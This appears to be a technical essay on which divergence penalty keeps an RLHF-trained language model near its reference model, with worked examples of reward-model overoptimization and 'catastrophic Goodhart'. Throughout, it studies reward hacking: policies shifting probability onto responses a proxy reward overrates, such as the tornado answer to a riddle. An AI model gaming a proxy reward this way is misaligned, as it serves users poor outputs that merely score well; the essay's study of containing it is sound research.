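# Choosing a divergence to keep a language model close to its reference model

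## Why a language model is held near a reference model, and how distance from it is measured

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then on example responses, and often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of responses that people prefer. Because people can't judge every response, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments, and then train the language model to score well on it. This score is a proxy reward, and it agrees only partly with the true reward, which is the quality the score is meant to measure.

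Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy reward. The penalty grows as the model being trained (the policy, π) moves away from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually the same model before the third stage. This requires a measure of distance between two probability distributions. Nearly everyone uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, though some researchers think it is too weak to keep the policy close to the reference model.

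### A reward learned from comparisons

People are bad at grading text on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found this in early trials and asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations instead. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed them two summaries of a Reddit post at a time. The usual bridge from such choices to a numerical reward r is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

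P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. Some versions, such as the one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), divide the difference by a noise scale. The larger the scale, the closer each label is to a coin toss. Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model by maximizing the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made.

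Those choices cover only the responses people saw, and most of those came from the reference model or something near it. Nothing in the fit pins down the score of text unlike any of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, print an example. They drew many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept whichever one a small reward model scored highest. With ten answers to choose from, the winner was "A sponge". With a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris. The small model scored the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23. A much larger model, which played the part of the human judge, scored them −0.34 and 0.48. (This is one riddle. With 30,000 answers the winner, something about potholes, did well on both scores. The averages over many prompts are far smoother.)

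### The penalized objective and the budget

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the main purpose of the penalty as limiting the harm from reward errors, by keeping the policy on responses like those the reward model trained on. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts x,

E_{y∼π}[r̂(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

where r̂ is the proxy reward, D is the chosen divergence and β is the penalty coefficient. A large β keeps the policy close. Aouad and colleagues write the same problem with a divergence budget: maximize the expected proxy reward subject to D(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. For reverse KL the two forms trace out the same set of solutions, because each budget that actually binds corresponds to some β, which acts as the price of one more unit of divergence.

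Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. So for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target distance of 6 nats for a task that rewarded vivid description and 10 nats for one that rewarded cheerfulness.

KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a policy samples only from a subset of the reference model's responses, without changing their relative odds, its KL from the reference model is the logarithm of one over the subset's probability under that model. Keeping only the best 1% therefore gives a KL of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. These are totals for a whole response. The policies of Ziegler and colleagues generated 24 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so their 6 nats came to a quarter of a nat per token.

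### The family of f-divergences

All the measures in common use start from the density ratio, u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). A ratio of 100 means that the policy produces the response a hundred times as often as the reference model does. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the ratio is always 1. An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it the same way:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[f(u)].

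Because f is convex, the result is never negative. It is zero when the two distributions match, and only then if f is strictly convex around 1, as *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) requires.

The table below uses the generators f that Wang and colleagues list. The last column shows a toy case in which the reference model assigns probability 0.001 to one response, the policy assigns it 0.1, and the probabilities of all other responses shrink by the same factor.

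| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Plain reading | Toy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | Average log density ratio over the policy's own responses. High when the policy favors what the reference model rarely writes. | 0.37 |
| Forward KL | −log u | Average of log(1/u) over the reference model's responses. High when the policy drops what the reference model would write. | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | KL from each distribution to the midpoint of the two, added together. Never above 2 log 2. | 0.07 |
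| Total variation | ½ · abs(u − 1) | Share of probability that has moved from some responses to others. Never above 1. | 0.10 |
| Alpha-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | A slide from reverse KL (α near 0) to forward KL (α near 1). | 0.17 at α = ½ |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | Variance of the density ratio under the reference model. Large ratios dominate. | 9.8 |

The raw sizes in the last column mean little because each divergence has its own β, so it is more useful to compare how they grow. If the reference probability of that response were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, and the policy still produced it a tenth of the time, reverse KL would rise from 0.37 to about 1.06 and chi-squared from 9.8 to about 10,000, while forward KL and total variation would hardly change.

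The names for the two directions of KL divergence are confusing. "Reverse" KL is KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the policy first. It is called reverse because ordinary supervised training minimizes the "forward" KL, which puts the fixed distribution first and the model second. Statistics textbooks often call the divergence generated by u log u, which is reverse KL here, simply the KL divergence.

The scale of chi-squared also varies between papers. Some put a ½ in front of (u − 1)², which gives half the variance. The same β then gives half the penalty, so anyone comparing coefficients across papers has to check which version each one uses. The Jensen–Shannon generator in the table gives twice the usual textbook value because of a similar difference in scaling.

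### How reverse KL became the default

Reverse KL is convenient because it is an average over the policy's own responses, which reinforcement learning already generates. The trainer needs no extra samples and just subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens, and the trainer can account for the penalty token by token. The squared ratio in chi-squared does not split into a sum this way. The best policy under reverse KL also has a simple form, π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β), rescaled to sum to one. If one response beats another by β points of reward, its odds against the other are e times what they were under the reference model.

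The early papers partly support this account. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the per-response form and used the exponential formula to estimate how well a perfect optimizer would do on a test task. The estimate was noticeably better than their policies' results after two million training samples, and more training closed most of the gap. But they gave reasons other than convenience for the penalty. They wrote that it acts as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from settling on a few responses, and that it keeps the policy where the reward is valid. In the style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues repeat the first two reasons. Only the entropy bonus depends on the direction of the KL, since KL(π ‖ π_ref) contains the negative entropy of π. Any divergence in the table would serve the other purposes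 to some extent. Both teams followed Jaques and colleagues, who had used KL in earlier work on dialogue, and neither compared it with another divergence when introducing the penalty.

Habit seems to explain the rest of KL's adoption. In the LessWrong discussion of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a commenter who writes as "we", evidently for the team behind the 2022 paper, says they measured optimization with KL mostly because earlier work had. By 2023, Wang and colleagues described reverse KL as the default choice. The commenter also says that KL puts "a hard constraint on how much the logits can change" (logits are the raw scores behind token probabilities). That claim is too strong, since one response in the toy case above became a hundred times likelier at a KL of 0.37 nats.

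### The 2022 overoptimization curve

Stiennon and colleagues had already used human judges to study over-optimization of a reward model. They trained summarizers against an early reward model with different values of β, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were the opposite of what the labelers preferred. However, human labels cost too much to measure this effect in detail.

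Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by replacing the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT models. They treated this model's score, the "gold" score, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and tracked the gold score throughout.

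They plotted it against d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref), because KL behaves like a squared distance. The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold curves:

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. The first formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α/β were 3, for instance, the gold score would peak at d ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats, and fall beyond that. For reinforcement learning, α stayed almost the same across proxy sizes and β shrank smoothly as proxies grew, so a larger reward model mostly made the peak higher and moved it to a larger d. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), later fitted the first formula to methods that train no reward model.

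Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Their reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. The gold judge is a reward model of the same family as the proxies, so they may share errors that a person would not make. The setup also does not account for any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

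KL also turned out to be a poor common currency. Reinforcement learning used up far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, which adds KL and no reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal within a small budget. Within a single method the curves were regular. (Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning runs worked much like stopping them early.)

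Aouad and colleagues give a short argument for why the gain in true reward should scale with the square root of KL. Suppose the true reward of the reference model's responses follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits the gain of a policy at KL divergence K to at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy at 6 nats can therefore gain at most about 3.5 standard deviations of true reward, however good the reward model is. The argument needs the Gaussian assumption, or at least some limit on how often extreme rewards occur.

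Their second cap comes from the data. With M comparisons, at most 2M responses appear in the dataset, and the data carry no information about the rest. The gain therefore cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a typical prompt. The useful budget thus grows only like log M, so a thousand times as many comparisons justify about 7 more nats.

The experiments testing this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. With noise-free labels, the square root fit better for the two larger proxies. I read the experiments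 as good evidence that the peak grows very slowly with data, and as weaker evidence for that exact formula.

 

The theory explains why true reward rises and then levels off, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy is the expected true reward given the data. Under that proxy, every policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward, so extra optimization cannot hurt. For true reward to fall, the proxy must overrate responses far from its training data. Gao and colleagues reached a similar view. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. In their experiments the gold score fell, and they attributed most of the fall to the reward model failing on responses unlike its training data.

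## How each divergence shapes the policy that training aims for

An overrated response does no harm until training moves probability onto it. How much probability moves depends on the proxy reward, β and the divergence. For every f-divergence, a formula gives the best policy among all possible distributions over responses. Actual policies differ from this optimum because a network can't represent every distribution and training usually stops early. The formula still shows which policy training aims for, and that policy varies greatly between divergences.

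### The general optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Since π(y) = π_ref(y) · u(y), the penalized objective is an average over the reference model's responses:

E_{y∼π_ref}[u(y) · r̂(y) − β f(u(y))].

The ratio u can't be negative and must average 1. Now raise u slightly at one response. Per unit of reference probability, the objective gains r̂(y) and loses βf′(u(y)), where f′ is the slope of f. At the optimum this net gain must be the same for every response the policy still gives. If it weren't, moving some probability from a response with a low net gain to one with a high net gain would raise the objective. Call the shared value λ. Then

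r̂(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ, and so u(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r̂(y) − λ)/β).

The constant λ depends on the prompt but not on the response, and it is set so that u averages 1. A response gets zero probability if its net gain is below λ even at u = 0.

Because f is convex, a policy that meets this condition maximizes the objective. Let v be the density ratio of any other policy. A convex function lies above its tangents, so f(v) ≥ f(u) + f′(u)(v − u). Replacing βf′(u) with r̂ − λ shows that the objective at v is at most the objective at u plus λ times the average of v − u. Both ratios average 1, so the last term is zero. Where u = 0, βf′(0) is at least r̂ − λ, and the bound still holds because v − u is nonnegative there.

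Wang and colleagues proved the identity between reward and slope for divergences whose f′ is invertible and undefined at zero, a condition that keeps every response's probability above zero. Reverse KL, forward KL, the alpha-divergences between those two, and Jensen–Shannon meet this condition, but chi-squared and total variation do not. Wang and colleagues also give a version with the normalizing constant λ as a multiplier outside the inverse function, which holds only for reverse KL, where subtracting λ inside an exponential is the same as dividing outside it. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps λ inside, with one value per prompt. Conversely, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that any policy with suitable density ratios is the optimum for the reward βf′(u) computed from those ratios.

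For every divergence with an invertible slope, the density ratio depends on a response only through its proxy reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

### Solving for each divergence

For reverse KL, the slope is log u + 1, so u = exp((r̂ − λ)/β − 1). The λ and the 1 only rescale the result, so the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β).

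For forward KL the slope is −1/u, which gives u = β/(λ − r̂). The ratio u must be positive, so λ must be greater than the highest proxy reward. The ratio becomes very large for a response whose proxy reward is close to λ. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives both this optimum and the reverse KL one to check whether the two penalties are interchangeable. The two formulas differ, so the penalties are not interchangeable.

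For Jensen–Shannon, the slope is log(2u/(1 + u)), which approaches log 2 but never reaches it. Setting the slope equal to s = (r̂ − λ)/β and solving for u gives u = e^s/(2 − e^s). Here too the reward must stay below a limit, which is λ + β log 2.

For chi-squared with the ½ in front, the slope is u − 1, so

u = max(0, 1 + (r̂ − λ)/β).

The ratio rises linearly with the reward, except that a response whose reward is too far below λ gets exactly zero. Without the ½, β in this formula becomes 2β. The identity between reward and slope fails where the ratio is cut off at zero, so Huang and colleagues add a reverse KL term to the chi-squared penalty in their direct preference method.

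Total variation's slope takes only the values −½ and ½, so it has no inverse, but the optimum is still easy to find. Moving probability from one response to another raises the penalty by β per unit moved, however much has already moved. The optimal policy therefore assigns zero probability to any response whose reward is more than β below the best, moves that probability to the best response, and leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged.

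### Whether the slope keeps growing

Subtracting the identity for one response from the identity for another removes λ:

f′(u(y)) − f′(u(y′)) = (r̂(y) − r̂(y′))/β.

Differences in reward therefore determine differences in the slope f′(u). Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest proxy rewards. The response with the lowest reward has the lowest density ratio u, which is at most 1 because the ratios average 1 under the reference model. So no response has a slope above f′(1) + R/β. This limits u only if f′(u) rises above that value as u grows.

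If f′ grows without limit, the density ratio is at most exp(R/β) for reverse KL and 1 + R/β for chi-squared with the ½ factor. Huang and colleagues prove the same two caps, up to constant factors, for reverse KL and for their mixed penalty. With R = 15 and β = 1, the caps are about 3.3 million and 16.

If f′ levels off, the ratio may have no cap. Above u = 1, f′ can rise by at most log 2 for Jensen–Shannon, 1 for forward KL and 1/α for an alpha-divergence. For total variation, f′ jumps by 1 in total at u = 1. Once R/β exceeds this rise, reward differences no longer bound the ratio, and a response can take a large share of the probability however rare it was under the reference model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how training on automatically checkable rewards collapses onto one solution strategy, gives a bound for forward KL. If the best option leads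 every other by at least Δ, the others together keep at most β/Δ of the probability. The exact bound multiplies β/Δ by one minus the best option's reference probability, so that probability barely matters. An option that the reference model picks once in a trillion responses ends up with about as much probability as one it picks once in a million.

The same contrast appears in how strongly the policy reacts to a small reward error. With λ held fixed, a small change in r̂/β changes log u by 1/(u f″(u)) times as much, where f″ is the slope of f′. This factor is 1 for reverse KL at any ratio. For chi-squared it is 1/u, so the policy reacts less as a response becomes overrepresented. For forward KL it is u and for Jensen–Shannon 1 + u, so if training has already made a response a hundred times likelier, its log-ratio reacts to the next error about a hundred times as strongly as under reverse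 KL. Wu and colleagues use the largest value of this factor as a constant in their upper bound on how much a learner loses while it collects preferences during training. The constant is 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for a sum of chi-squared and reverse KL, and at least 1 for forward KL. In their simulations, with ten fixed actions, the mixed penalty also ended closer to its optimum than reverse KL did. But they measure each policy's shortfall on its own penalized objective, so the comparison doesn't show which policy gives better responses.

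### Three kinds of response

Suppose a reference model gives three kinds of response to a prompt. Ordinary ones have probability 0.899999 and proxy reward 0. Good ones have probability 0.1 and proxy reward 1. Flawed ones have probability 0.000001 and proxy reward 15, but their true reward is 0. The other two proxy rewards are correct. A policy's expected true reward is therefore the probability it gives to good responses, which is 0.1 for the reference model. Set β = 1.

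Under reverse KL, each reference probability is multiplied by e raised to the reward:

- ordinary: 0.899999 × 1 = 0.900
- good: 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272
- flawed: 0.000001 × 3,269,017 = 3.269

The total is 4.441. Dividing by it gives 20.3% ordinary, 6.1% good and 73.6% flawed.

Under forward KL, λ solves

0.899999/λ + 0.1/(λ − 1) + 0.000001/(λ − 15) = 1.

Because λ must exceed 15, the first term is at most 0.0600 and the second at most 0.0071. The third must make up the remaining 0.933, so λ is only about 0.000001 above 15. The shares are 6.0% ordinary, 0.7% good and 93.3% flawed.

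Under Jensen–Shannon, the flawed response is so close to the ceiling that e^(15−λ) is almost exactly 2, which makes e^(−λ) about 2/3,269,017, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁷. The density ratio is then about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary responses and 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ for good ones, and together they get less than one part in two million of the probability. Under total variation they get none, because their rewards are more than β below that of the flawed response.

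Under chi-squared with the ½, λ is simply the reference model's average proxy reward, provided no response reaches the cutoff. That average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.000001 × 15 = 0.100015. The density ratios are then:

- ordinary: 1 + 0 − 0.100015 = 0.90
- good: 1 + 1 − 0.100015 = 1.90
- flawed: 1 + 15 − 0.100015 = 15.90

The policy gives 81.0% ordinary responses, 19.0% good ones and 0.0016% flawed ones. Of the five policies, only this one has a higher true reward than the reference model.

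### What "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" leave out

Many papers describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on a few likely responses, and forward KL as "mass-covering" or "mode-covering", meaning that it spreads over everything. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) apply versions of this shorthand to penalties in language model training. The second even calls forward KL "zero-forcing", a term that textbooks use for reverse KL. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the loss of diversity after RLHF to reverse KL's mode-seeking property. In the example, forward KL does much worse than reverse KL at preventing collapse onto one odd response, although the shorthand suggests that forward KL would guard against it.

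The labels "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL come from a different problem, in which a model imitates a fixed target. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) explains that if the model is too simple to match the target, for instance because it has one peak where the target has several, minimizing reverse KL fits it to part of the target, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over the whole. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives a similar account. But in penalized training the reference model is not the target. Minimizing either penalty alone would return the reference model, and the reward pulls the policy away from it. At the optimum under reverse KL, every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability, and equally rewarded responses keep their relative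 odds, so any collapse comes from differences in reward.

Forward KL does guarantee that every response keeps at least 1/(1 + R/β) of its reference probability, where R is the range of the proxy reward. This is because the ceiling λ is at most β above the best proxy reward. If λ were higher, every density ratio would be below 1, and the policy's probabilities would sum to less than 1. For example, suppose β = 1 and there are two kinds of response, each with reference probability ½, with rewards of 0 and 15. Forward KL leaves the low-reward kind 3.2% of the probability, reverse KL leaves it about three parts in ten million, and chi-squared leaves it none.

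Chi-squared caps the density ratio at 1 + R/β but sets no floor, while forward KL sets a floor at 1/(1 + R/β) but has no cap once rewards differ by more than β. Forward KL therefore protects against forgetting what the reference model would say, but does little to stop the policy from concentrating on a rare flaw. Adding the two KL divergences combines forward KL's floor with reverse KL's exponential cap. Wu and colleagues also test this sum, whose generator is u log u − log u.

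The floor can also hurt performance. In a test on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL, and suggested that forward KL had kept the responses too varied.

### Changing β and the size of the error

Each divergence has its own β, so comparing them at their best β values is fairer. The table does this for the three-response example. It also shows how large the mistaken reward must be, at β = 1, for flawed responses to receive half the probability.

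| Divergence | Flawed share at β = 1 | Mistaken reward that takes half | Highest true reward at any β | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 100% | just over 1 | 0.100 | 15 or more |
| Jensen–Shannon | over 99.9999% | 1.4 | 0.109 | about 21.5 |
| Forward KL | 93.3% | 2.2 | 0.106 | about 14.9 |
| Reverse KL | 73.6% | 14.0 | 0.178 | about 1.35 |
| Chi-squared (with ½) | 0.0016% | 500,000 | 0.9998 | about 0.10 |

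Tuning β helps chi-squared far more than the others. With forward KL, a β large enough to suppress flawed responses also blocks nearly all the real improvement. Reverse KL does better, but its best setting raises the probability of good responses only from 10% to 17.8%. With chi-squared, a β of 0.1 moves nearly all the probability onto good responses and leaves 0.015% on flawed ones.

The third column illustrates the criterion about slopes. If the flaw were even rarer, the first three numbers in the column would hardly change, while the number for reverse KL would grow with the logarithm of the rarity and the number for chi-squared would grow in proportion to the rarity.

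Chi-squared also fails if β is small enough. For β below 0.1, the share of flawed responses is roughly 0.000014/β, which is 1.4% at β = 0.001, 14% at 0.0001 and 50% at 0.000028. When the flaw isn't rare, chi-squared fails at much larger β. If the reference model gave flawed responses 1% of the time instead of once in a million, and ordinary responses correspondingly less often, chi-squared at β = 1 would raise the flawed share to 16%. It would raise a 5% share to 76% and a 10% share to 100%. No penalty on distance from the reference model can do much about a flaw that the reference model often shows.

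The example also favors chi-squared because the rare response is bad. The penalty depends only on the density ratio, so it is the same whether or not a rare response deserves its high reward. If the reward of 15 were correct, the reverse KL policy at β = 1 would have an average true reward of 11.1, and the chi-squared policy would have 0.19.

When the proxy reward is right, this kind of loss is at most β · D(π* ‖ π_ref) relative to any target policy π*, because the trained policy scores at least as well as π* on the penalized objective. Huang and colleagues call this loss bias, and bound it for their penalty by β times the target's concentrability. If the target always gives a single response with reference probability p, its reverse KL is log(1/p) and its chi-squared divergence is (1/p − 1)/2. These are 2.3 and 4.5 at p = 0.1, but 13.8 and about 500,000 when p is one in a million. For common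 improvements, chi-squared is only somewhat slower. With no flawed response at all, β = 1 would raise good responses to 23% under reverse KL and 19% under chi-squared.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) concludes from the same tradeoff that a penalty of this type needs a reference policy or a proxy reward that is already fairly good. Otherwise, a strong penalty limits performance, and a weak one lets the policy exploit errors in the proxy reward.

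### The penalty as protection against a worst-case reward

There is another way to read the penalty, as insurance against the proxy reward being wrong. Imagine an opponent who may lower the reward of each response y by an amount Δ(y), or raise it if Δ(y) is negative. Define the price of a change as

c(Δ) = the maximum over all policies π of E_π[Δ] − β D(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the best score in the same penalized problem with Δ used as the reward. Because c(Δ) is a maximum, no policy can have E_π[Δ] above β D(π ‖ π_ref) + c(Δ). It follows that

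E_π[r̂ − Δ] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β D(π ‖ π_ref) − c(Δ).

Suppose an opponent can lower the policy's reward by subtracting Δ(y) from the reward for each response y. Each divergence defines a function of Δ, and if the opponent may make only changes for which this function is zero or less, the policy's average reward never falls below its penalized score. For reverse KL the function is β log E_{y∼π_ref}[exp(Δ(y)/β)], and the worst permitted change lowers the average reward to exactly the penalized score.

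Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version that covers tasks with many successive decisions and any concave objective. Training with a penalty gives the same value as a game in which the opponent picks a new reward, the agent maximizes it, and the opponent is penalized for departing from the original reward. They also proved that the policy trained with the penalty is optimal for the opponent's chosen reward when no penalty is applied to the policy.

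Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the permitted changes for KL and the alpha-divergences. They call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the forward KL and write the penalty weight as 1/β, so the formulas here are converted from theirs. For reverse KL, the worst permitted change lowers the reward of each response by β log u. In the three-response example at β = 1, it takes 13.5 points from the flawed response and adds 1.5 to the ordinary one and 0.5 to the good one, so all three end at 1.49. Following earlier work by Ortega and Lee, Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, meaning that the agent has no reason to prefer one of its options to another against the worst case. Indifference also weakens the optimality result of Husain and colleagues for a single choice among responses, because every policy is optimal for the worst-case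 reward if all responses tie.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the real error is one of the permitted changes. An error that only overrates responses never is. The policies in the maximum include the reference model, so the maximum is at least the error's average under the reference model, which is positive. The inequality still holds for such an error if the maximum is subtracted.

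In the example, the real error is 15 points on the flawed response and zero elsewhere. Under reverse KL at β = 1, the guarantee subtracts log 4.269, or 1.45, for this error from the policy's penalized score of log 4.441, or 1.49. That leaves a guaranteed true reward of only 0.04, less than the reference model already had, though the actual value is 0.061. At β = 2 the deduction falls to 0.004 and the guarantee rises to 0.125, which is more than the reference model had. At β = 1 the deduction for the same error is 11.3 under forward KL and 13.6 under Jensen–Shannon, which makes their guarantees useless. Under chi-squared it is about 0.0001.

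The ranking can reverse when no response is rare. Brekelmans and colleagues plot the protected rewards for a choice between two actions with a penalty weight of 0.1. In their numbering, the alpha-divergence with α = −1 lies beyond forward KL, and the one with α = 3 lies beyond chi-squared. Compared with KL, the first protects against a wider set of reward changes and the second against a narrower set. With two actions and a uniform reference, no density ratio can exceed 2, so the slope at larger ratios has no effect.

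Husain and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, using a method that penalizes KL from a uniform choice of actions. They added a bonus to low rewards, trained on the altered reward, and measured performance on the original. The bonus was about 5 points wherever the reward was −5 or lower in a pendulum-balancing task, and about 3 points wherever the reward was zero or negative in a running-robot task. In both tasks a moderate penalty did better than none, and a large one did worse. The bonuses are moderate errors in low-reward situations that an untrained agent often meets, so these tests don't cover the rare and very large error that separates the divergences in the example.

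## When a limit on reverse KL fails to contain reward errors

Let the error of a response be the gap between its proxy reward and its true reward, X(y) = r̂(y) − r(y). When a policy moves away from the reference model, its true reward rises by the rise in proxy reward minus the rise in average error. A KL budget helps to the extent that it caps the rise in error. The worst-case inequality for reverse KL gives such a cap. For every policy π at KL divergence K from the reference model, and for every β > 0,

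E_π[X] ≤ βK + β log E_{y∼π_ref}[exp(X(y)/β)].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Here β is a free parameter, not the penalty coefficient, so one can choose β to minimize the right-hand side.

### The cap for thin-tailed errors

Suppose the errors are Gaussian-like. Precisely, let m be the average error of the reference model's responses, and suppose that for some σ the reference model's average of exp(s(X − m)) is at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every s. For a Gaussian error, the two sides are equal and σ is the standard deviation. The argument that Aouad and colleagues use to cap the gain in true reward then caps the rise in average error in the same way:

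E_π[X] − E_{π_ref}[X] ≤ σ√(2K).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound for any reward with such tails. The bound holds regardless of how the errors relate to quality. A better training algorithm can't exceed it, because it depends only on how the reward varies over the reference model's responses. With σ = 1, the cap is 3.5 points at 6 nats and 4.5 at 10, so if the proxy reward rose by 5 points within 6 nats, the true reward rose by at least 1.5.

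But σ can be much larger than the standard deviation of the error. In the three-response example, the flawed response has an error of 15 and a probability of one in a million. The standard deviation is 0.015, but the smallest σ that meets the condition is 2.85, because the exponential gives so much weight to a rare large error. A few thousand samples from the reference model would almost certainly not include the flawed response, so an estimate of σ based on them would be close to zero.

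If no reward error is larger than M in absolute size and reverse KL is at most K, the mean error can differ between the trained and reference models by at most M√(2K). Mroueh derives this limit from Pinsker's inequality, which caps total variation at √(K/2), but calls the assumption of bounded errors unrealistic. Most reward models end in a layer that can output any number.

The cap on the average error is looser when the errors have a thicker tail. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, the average error can rise by 8.2 points with a KL limit of 6 nats and by 12.6 with a limit of 10, almost in proportion to the limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite for every β, so the inequality gives no cap.

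### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL budget does not cap the average proxy reward when the distribution of proxy rewards is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. However high the target average and however small the KL budget, some policy exceeds the target within the budget.

To construct one, pick a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. Let q(t) be the reference model's probability of producing a response with a proxy reward above t. Scale up all those responses by the same factor until their total probability is c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. Each of those responses is worth more than t and they now occur a c/t share of the time, so they add at least c to the average reward. The KL cost is approximately

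(c/t) · log((c/t)/q(t)).

With an exponential tail, log(1/q(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the reverse KL approaches a positive constant. With a heavy tail, log(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the reverse KL shrinks toward zero as t rises, while the average reward stays at c or above. Because c can be any number, the average reward can be made arbitrarily high while the reverse KL stays close to zero.

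Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a bell shape but tails that fall only like 1/t³. They raise the probability of a reward above t to 1/t^0.8, slightly more than 1/t, so that the average keeps growing. Working out three thresholds gives:

| Threshold t | Reference probability of a reward above t | Raised to | Average reward | KL in nats |
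|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 23.8 | 0.00046 |

(They add that raising the probability only to 1/t would make the average converge to 1. The limit is actually 1.5, because rewards above t average about 1.5t under this distribution.)

The same construction works for a language model. The reward depends only on the finished response, so we can rescale the probability of each response according to its reward. Some choice of token probabilities then reproduces the rescaled distribution exactly. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum for any β, since some policies have an enormous proxy reward and almost no penalty.

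Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their account, the proxy reward goes to infinity while the true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. If the true reward has thin tails at both ends, the Donsker–Varadhan bound applies to it too, so its average can't rise or fall much when the KL is near zero. If the true reward has a heavy lower tail, meaning that disasters are rare but not exponentially rare, the same construction can push its average down without limit.

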